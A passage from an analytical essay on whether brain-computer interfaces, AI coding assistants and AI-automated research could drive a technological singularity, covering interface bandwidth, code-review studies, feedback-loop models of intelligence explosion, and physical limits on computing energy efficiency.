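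Another possibility is that plans and ideas form faster inside the brain than any behaviour reveals. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that nobody has measured this, since every estimate comes from people acting through an ordinary body. But he argues that a person using an interface would have to choose among the ideas. A word active in the brain may be only one of several candidates, and an action the brain prepares may never happen. A device that transmitted all of these would produce more data without communicating more of what the person means. Improving its ability to read the brain would give the user more candidates to accept or reject.

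In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle defends interfaces with many channels on other grounds. His company, Paradromics, makes them, so he has an interest in the answer. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. Similarly, reading a slow decision reliably may take a very detailed recording. That justifies more electrodes, but they do not make decisions any faster.

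### What implants can do now

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the number had passed 30 and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial in people with severe paralysis from the nerve disease ALS. Such a trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough for approval. No regulator has approved the implant for general use.

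The company measures cursor control in bits per second, based on the number of targets a participant hits and the number available. It says able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, which is 3.3 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's rule of one bit per character. An earlier implant from another group decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second.

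Scores from different cursor tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse, and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, an interface that requires no surgery. Implants are far better than Brainfingers, but their users started with little or no movement and, at their best, now do about as well as someone with a mouse. Implants therefore help paralysed people a great deal but offer almost no gain to anyone who can already use a mouse.

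More computing does improve the interface. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink now trains its decoding software on 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. The company moved a model from one participant to another, retrained only 1 per cent of it, and got better results than with the second participant's existing software. Such gains make control smoother and more accurate without new electrodes. They can bring a participant closer to the limit of human decision-making, but they don't raise that limit.

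Putting skills into the brain looks less promising. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on particular hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so a pattern copied from one brain would not fit another person's body. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into a brain, which is closer to what Kurzweil has in mind.

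### Programmers with AI assistants

People can use AI assistants without an implant, and programmers have used them long enough for researchers to measure the effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose managers had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally check before they become part of the program, rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

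The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. With the growth in pull requests, these figures imply that people reviewed about 1.6 times as many changes as before and that about six times as many went through without any human review, which is mainly how the company kept pace. Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

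The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so quality did not obviously suffer. But fewer people were checking the changes, and developers reverse only the mistakes that someone notices.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses projects from 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes made without AI, while the rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

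Finished software also increases less than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not. It measured coding activity in commits, the individual changes a developer saves.

| What they measured | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits, with tools that complete lines of code | 40% |
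| Commits, with interactive agents added | 140% |
| Commits, with autonomous agents added | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

MIT Sloan gives the figures for projects and releases. The number of new apps in the app stores rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and bring it to users, and a chain of tasks moves no faster than its slowest parts allow. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In the formula that economists usually use for this, output is then

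Y = (a × M^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where M is machine effort, H is human effort and a is the weight of the machine's part. Suppose that the two parts have equal weight and that human effort stays the same. If machine effort rises to 2.8 times its former level, output rises by 24 per cent. With unlimited machine effort, output rises by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, and the ceiling would be higher if machines did a larger part of the work. But with an elasticity this low, faster machines soon stop helping unless people also do more or machines take over the human tasks.

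The gap between commits and releases may have other causes. AI tools may split the same work into more commits, and some projects may need longer to reach users. App use may have failed to grow because of another human limit, the number of hours a day people can spend on apps. Still, a shortage of human attention would explain both the pressure on reviewers and the small rise in releases.

Automated review has not clearly relieved that pressure. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI review helped them work better and faster. But those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and some worried about relying on it too much.

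### Whether users gain or lose skill

Some tools change their users' minds. Xie and Alanwar describe studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match even large sets of objects one to one without error, but fail as soon as they have to remember the quantity. Number words are therefore a tool for holding quantities in mind. Learning to read physically changes the brain, creating an area that responds to written words. Most of these changes occur even in people who learn as adults.

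People learn number words and reading through practice, but an AI assistant can make practice unnecessary. In a 2025 paper on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report that students with access to an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics exercises. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this loss. The effect on skill therefore seems to depend on how much of the work the user still does.

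Users are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* recounts a METR trial in which developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much AI has improved their work or thinking.

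### If the machine does the thinking

People could escape the bottleneck by no longer trying to follow what the machines do. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A person would then use those 10 bits per second mostly to choose goals. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 options every second, and each choice could set off any amount of computing, though the narrow channel would still limit how much people can specify and check.

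It is unclear whether more computing power would augment a human mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is a man with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook and trusts it as other people trust their memories. They suggested that the notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he always has it with him, accepts what it contains without hesitation, and consciously endorsed each entry in the past. An AI assistant could meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the third if nobody had read its program.

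Jiang similarly holds that what an implant reads from the brain becomes a person's own communication only when that person selects, recognises and authorises it. Angle worries about a different loss of control. He thinks an AI copilot that performs most of a disabled person's movements would take away that person's experience of being the one who acts, even if the movements were exactly what the person had asked for.

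But conscious approval can't be necessary for everything a mind does. The brain reduces a billion bits per second to about ten, and nobody approves the steps. A machine could in principle work the same way, doing enormous amounts of unseen processing to support one person's perceptions and choices. We would have some reason to call that an enhanced mind, especially if the person came to understand more as a result. If the person only set goals and received finished work, they would be more like a company director, who can achieve far more with a very capable staff than alone but does not think any better.

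Kurzweil forecasts that merging with machines will multiply people's intelligence a billionfold, so the biological brain would contribute about a billionth of the total. Whether the result is an enhanced person depends on how much influence the brain keeps. If the brain only approves what the machine part has already worked out, the result would be close to Good's ultraintelligent machine with a human owner.

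## Could smarter machines speed up the hardware that runs them?

Computing power could bring about a singularity without improving human thinking if machines used it to design better machines. The doubling time would have to shrink, which could happen if each generation of computers did the research for the next one faster. If computing power kept doubling every two years, it would become very large but never reach infinity, and no date on its curve would stand out from the others.

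### A series that ends after four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published a version of this argument in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed it to a few lines in 1996. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work for each doubling. Machines as able as those researchers then take over, and they run on the chips they design. After two years they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year. The following doublings take six months, three months and so on:

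2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Moore's law would then break down by speeding up, not by slowing down as most people expect.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

- Machines do all the research, as well as people do.
- Research consists entirely of thinking, so it speeds up in proportion to the chips.
- Better chips make each researcher think faster, instead of just letting more researchers work side by side.
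- Every doubling takes the same amount of work.
- New chips reach all the researchers as soon as the design is finished.
- No physical limit stops the series.

The assumption that each doubling takes equal work is false, but correcting it changes the result only modestly. Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling of chip density took 14 per cent more work than the last. At that rate, each cycle would last 57 per cent as long as the one before, and the series would end after about 4.7 years instead of four.

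The assumption about thinking speed is more doubtful, because clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s and chips have since improved mostly by doing more things at once. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains why working in parallel helps with some problems and not others. One processor needs about N steps to add N numbers, but N processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log N steps. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity cannot be divided this way, because each step needs the result of the last. The longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time, however many processors there are. Research probably contains both kinds of work, so doubling computing power may not halve the time it takes.

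Instant delivery of new chips is the least realistic assumption. By the tenth cycle, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in 34 hours.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general condition for a runaway. Suppose that capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = a × I^p

where a is a constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at the time I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), where I₀ is its starting value. In the speed-doubling argument p is 2, because faster chips raise the speed of research in addition to the amount that each percentage gain adds. With a starting speed of 1 and an initial doubling time of two years, a is about 0.35 and the end comes after 2.9 years. This is earlier than four years because the equation gives researchers their faster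 chips continuously, without waiting for the end of a cycle.

### When half of each cycle is physical

Now suppose that one of the original two years goes into physical work, such as building factories and processing silicon, and that faster chips shorten only the other year. The nth cycle then takes 1 + 1/2^(n−1) years.

| Cycle | Length if all work is thinking | Total time | Length if half is physical | Total time |
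|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 1.25 years | 4.75 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 1.13 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 34 hours | just under 4 years | just over 1 year | 12 years |

No cycle falls below one year, so the growth stays exponential. It becomes twice as fast as Moore's law but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if a fraction f of a task can't go faster, the whole task can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f. If a tenth of the work is physical, doublings could eventually come about every two and a half months, but no faster.

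This reasoning holds only if the physical part of each cycle has a minimum length. If better machines made the physical work 10 per cent shorter in every cycle, without limit, the series would end in 12 years. Such a minimum seems likely. Sandberg points out that larger moving parts respond more slowly. A controller that runs a thousand times faster therefore waits a thousand times as many of its own steps for the same machine. Smaller machines would respond faster, but a chip factory also has to be built, supplied and tested.

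### How long chips and data centres take

C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production, with "no shortcuts available" (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026). The company does not say how much of that time is physical work. If half of a six-year programme were thinking and AI eliminated that half, three years would remain.

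TSMC introduces new processes more often than every five to seven years because it develops several at once. This overlap doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because researchers can't use a chip to speed up their work until it exists. If the whole sequence keeps taking about six years, there is time before 2045 for only three successive generations that each start with the finished chips of the last.

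Chips also need data centres to run in. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, takes about two years to build. Companies can build data centres while TSMC prepares a new process. Local opposition can also hold up projects, and faster thinking would not make planning disputes go away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

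### Three feedback loops

The speed-doubling argument involves only one kind of improvement, but AI could contribute to its own progress in several ways. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops and estimate how likely each is to accelerate once AI does all the relevant work.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Together with the loops above it |
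|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing processes | Months to change factories, many months to make the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Use robots to build and run factories and mine materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are the researchers' own rough judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chip production loop has the best odds of accelerating, but it is also the slowest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so this loop would need only a little technical progress to accelerate, unless scarce materials became much harder to extract. Software has the shortest delay, but its improvements may become harder to find too quickly for progress to accelerate.

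Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it to produce training data. Much knowledge about chips, by contrast, passes between specialists outside those companies, and researchers must test new manufacturing methods in the physical world. They expect robots to take over chip production last.

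A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but even a successful design has little effect until many of the chips have been made. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of NVIDIA's sales that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate from Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That is fast for an industry, but seven months is far longer than the last cycles of the speed-doubling argument.

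Because of such delays, Davidson and colleagues think it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, a possibility that earlier writers took seriously. In one scenario they find plausible, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only once robots build the factories.

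### What each doubling must return

A feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles the output. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) shows why with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI researchers need only half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two of them. Further doublings of efficiency take more papers, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

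| | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| Progress stays exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 months |
| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

In the explosive case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the series ends after eight months. Discoveries become harder to find in all three cases, and the outcome depends on whether that difficulty grows faster or more slowly than the number of researchers.

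Eth and Davidson express this as the return r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| Return r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer |
| 1 | Same length |
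| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter |
| 5 | 43% shorter |

A loop that fizzles out could still produce rapid gains at first. With a return of 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

For software, Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, which is barely above the threshold, and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which extends to both sides of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the source of that estimate, gives about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

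Hardware research has a better record. Davidson and colleagues report about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research input. The figure for chip density is almost the same, since density doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers doubled about four times. But if research still doubles every ten years and density follows TSMC's roadmap, density now doubles only about once for each doubling of research. Growth in computing power per dollar has slowed less, partly because of shorter number formats and other gains that engineers can't repeat for long. The historical rate is therefore a poor guide to what AIs doing chip research would achieve today.

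### Better software on the same chips

The software loop could accelerate even if Moore's law ended. When a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many. A company can copy the improved program to every machine it owns without building a factory.

Software has improved quickly before, as the estimates for image recognition and language models show. But people did that research, and they had better hardware every year.

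Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. He argues that adding more minds to a society does not make any of them more intelligent, and that larger groups don't reliably make better decisions. He wrote in 2012, before most of the recent gains in software, but the problem of coordination remains. Eth and Davidson concede that their projections unrealistically treat ten researchers working for one month as equal to one researcher working for ten months. They expect AI systems to lose less from working in parallel than people do, because copies of the same system could share what they know.

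Training time limits this loop, just as factories limit the others. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, doublings could not come faster than every three months. Some improvements avoid this delay because developers can add them to a finished model, and more efficient algorithms would shorten the training runs.

### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they have to run tests, which use computing power. In 2024, only about 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

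The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that researchers could keep making their experiments more efficient for a long time. It also argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than labour can replace other inputs elsewhere in the economy, and that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power would not slow the explosion until its late stages. A large supply of careful thinkers could certainly choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. But the evidence is limited, as Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for experimental computing, and they describe it as inconclusive.

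In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson identifies a more specific crux, whether the important discoveries on small models also work on large ones. If they do, researchers can run very many experiments that each use little compute. If the best ideas show their value only at a large scale, each test takes a large share of the available chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results favour the second possibility, because the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale.

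Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of such dependence. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 achieves nothing more. With algorithms that good, doubling T to 200 would quadruple capability to 40,000. In a world like this, a software explosion would stop and wait for hardware, and the next generation of chips would release a backlog of good ideas.

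Better hardware may also have driven past progress in software. The essay *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* suggests that there are always plenty of promising ideas, but that most are hard to explore until computers become fast enough. One way to test this is to check whether algorithms that divide their work among many processors keep improving faster than those that proceed step by step, since chips have gained more from parallel work than from raw speed. If the explanation is right, a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow software too, and the software loop would depend on Moore's law.

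### How strong the feedback is now

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of the work. The company has not found a sustained twofold acceleration of progress, which is unsurprising given Amdahl's law. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude did that share instantly, the other 74 per cent would still limit the speed-up to 1.35 times.

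Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole software loop. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold gain.
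- The response of research to capability is the proportional increase in research effort for each additional point on the index. Nobody has measured it directly.

The unmeasured response, the productivity gain from each point, would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early coding tools had no clear effect on productivity, while Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs.

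This result could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same range. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate, which includes all kinds of software progress, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough.

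The other evidence shows an upward trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. They also report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

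Such uneven ability would produce spurts of progress rather than a lasting explosion. If two processes each use half the computing power of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them, the run will still need at least half as much computing power as before. In a real example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

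AI already helps design hardware. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange circuits on its TPU chips since 2020, though other researchers dispute how much it improves on existing tools. AlphaEvolve also found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a later TPU. These examples show that the chip-technology loop has begun, but they concern single steps in design and don't shorten the years TSMC needs to develop a process and build the factories for it.

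Machines could speed up hardware growth more simply by earning the money for more chips, which wouldn't require them to understand chip design. This loop is much like the investment feedback Kurzweil described, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obviously active already.

### What a faster mind would notice

In the speed-doubling argument, the researchers see no acceleration by their own clocks, because every doubling still takes them two years of thinking, as it did under Moore's law. Hutter develops this point by imagining a simulated world whose inhabitants run on ever faster computers. If their surroundings speed up as much as their minds, they can't detect any change, because their conversations, clocks and simulated weather all keep the same pace relative to one another. They would notice a difference only if they could look out at the real world, which would appear to slow down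 and finally stop.

People watching from outside, by contrast, would see the simulated society speed up until they could no longer follow it, even with slow-motion recordings. Hutter doubts that they would still recognise it as intelligent, because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise. A speed explosion could therefore happen without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing it as an explosion of intelligence.

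If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, Hutter expects it to make better decisions, since it can think longer about each observation. But it receives less new information for every hour of thought, and at some point more thinking about the same facts probably stops helping.

Machines that design real chips would be in this position. They could speed up a simulated factory along with their own minds, but the simulated factory would produce no chips for them to run on. The real factory would not speed up with them, and two years of construction would feel like two thousand to machines thinking at a thousand times human speed.

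## How much computation does physics allow per joule and per kilogram?

Machines that design better chips can keep shortening the doubling time only while chips can still physically be improved. The nearest limit is energy efficiency. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so FLOP per joule determines how much computing a power supply and a cooling system can support. Chips of today's type could probably become about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100. Chips that wasted as little energy as thermodynamics permits could be tens of thousands of times more efficient than that. Computers that never erase information could in theory go further, and the limits from quantum mechanics and gravity are so remote that they hardly constrain engineers.

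### The ceiling for today's chips

Computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation, while AI accelerators such as NVIDIA's P100 use picojoules, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years, according to Rahman (2024) in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the limit of this improvement for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all processors. A CMOS chip stores each bit as an electric charge and loses that charge's energy as heat when the bit changes.

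Ho and his co-authors add up the energy that a chip spends on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning the charge it stores per volt. L is the length of wire each switch has to charge, and V is the voltage. The calculation excludes leakage current because modern designs can make it very small.

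For Q, they started from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. This is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joule at 300 kelvin (27 °C). (They give 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the estimate.) A reliable switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy, because thermal noise would otherwise flip it too often.

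To estimate N, the number of switches per FLOP, Ho and his co-authors counted the parts of a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which need 368 transistors, or about 300 with some optimisation. Only about a tenth of them switch at any step, so the minimum is 30 switches per FLOP. A real chip also needs circuits that control the calculation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock step. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, this is about ten times what a bare multiplier needs, so they set the upper end at 3,000 switches.

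Wires are harder to improve, since their capacitance per metre has stayed almost constant for 15 years. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) gives the minimum as πε₀ / ln(d/a), where ε₀ is a constant of nature and d/a depends on how far apart the wires are relative to their thickness. If d/a is 4, the minimum is 2 × 10^-11 farad per metre, a tenth of today's value, which is also the lower end of the range Ho and colleagues chose.

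Lowering the voltage would help more, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. But at room temperature, a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum, it would carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and complex circuits would make too many errors. Ho and colleagues therefore considered voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

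| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the midpoints, transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joule per FLOP and wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, which together allow about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15, because high energy use by either transistors or wires is enough to make the total high.

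This figure is for 4-bit numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy. The ceiling for 16-bit numbers is therefore 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. At 40 per cent a year, that improvement would take about 16 years from 2023. Ho and colleagues also cite a slower trend for graphics chips, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, it would take about 21 years.

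The uncertainty is large. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the ceiling between 1.6 × 10^14 and 10^17 4-bit FLOP per joule, a range of two standard deviations either way. At the low end, chips could improve only sevenfold over the H100.

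The energy NVIDIA's chips need for a trillion 16-bit FLOP fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024, according to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026). The B200 therefore performs 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule and could improve about 130-fold before reaching the central estimate. Efficiency rose by 82 per cent a year from 2016 to 2020, but by only 31 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024. At the slower rate, chips would reach the central estimate around 2042. The newer Rubin chips may not continue even that trend. Their power consumption has risen from about 1 kilowatt to around 2, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds that they do not always perform more FLOP per joule than the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

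Efficiency has more room to improve in calculations with shorter numbers. Halving the length of the numbers could in principle make multiplier circuits four times as efficient, but it usually only doubles peak speed. The B200 should therefore perform about 9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, roughly one five-hundredth of the ceiling.

Energy also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At peak speed, a dollar spent on the chip and its power buys about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. If future chips were free and ran at the central estimate of efficiency, a dollar of electricity would buy 10^22 FLOP. Unless electricity became much cheaper, price-performance could then rise only about 2,000-fold, far less than the billionfold gain in Kurzweil's forecast.

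These calculations apply to chips that work digitally, move data along ordinary wires and lose their switching energy as heat. Optical connections or computing inside the memory might do better, but any computer that erases information is still subject to the Landauer limit.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Imagine a bit as a single gas molecule in a box with two halves. If the molecule is on the left, the bit is 0, and if it is on the right, the bit is 1. To erase the bit, we have to make it 0 whatever it was before. One way is to remove the partition and push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule can only be on the left. Pushing against one molecule at temperature T while halving its volume takes work:

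∫ (kT / V) dV, from half the volume to the whole = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up no hotter than before, so all of this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. No other mechanism can erase a bit and release less heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which reduces the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

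Rolf Landauer of IBM published this argument in 1961, but the amounts of heat are so small that no one tested it directly until 2012. Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a glass bead in water, two micrometres across, in either of two neighbouring positions. They then lowered the barrier between the positions and tilted the trap, so that the bead ended in the same place wherever it had started. The more slowly they did this, the less heat it released, and the average approached kT ln 2. In 2014, a Canadian group with a more precise trap measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which agrees with the predicted 0.69 kT. A 2016 experiment with tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory, also agreed with the limit.

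Cooling the computer doesn't help much on Earth. At 4 kelvin, erasing a bit releases only a seventy-fifth as much heat as at 300 kelvin. But an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total energy equals the room-temperature limit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes superconducting circuits that computed at 4 kelvin with less energy than the limit because they did not erase information. According to the paper, they were no more practical than ordinary superconducting or refrigerated chips and apparently could not be scaled up to a useful size.

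A computer could also avoid erasing anything by writing every result into blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine supplied with blank memory can record any amount of information while producing almost no heat. But making the memory blank uses the energy that the machine appears to save. The Landauer limit applies to a computer that reuses its memory, as any computer that runs for a long time must.

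### Converting erased bits to FLOP

At 300 kelvin, one joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits. How many FLOP that allows depends on how many bits each operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses eight bits. The other two bits allow for intermediate steps. On that estimate, the ceiling is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

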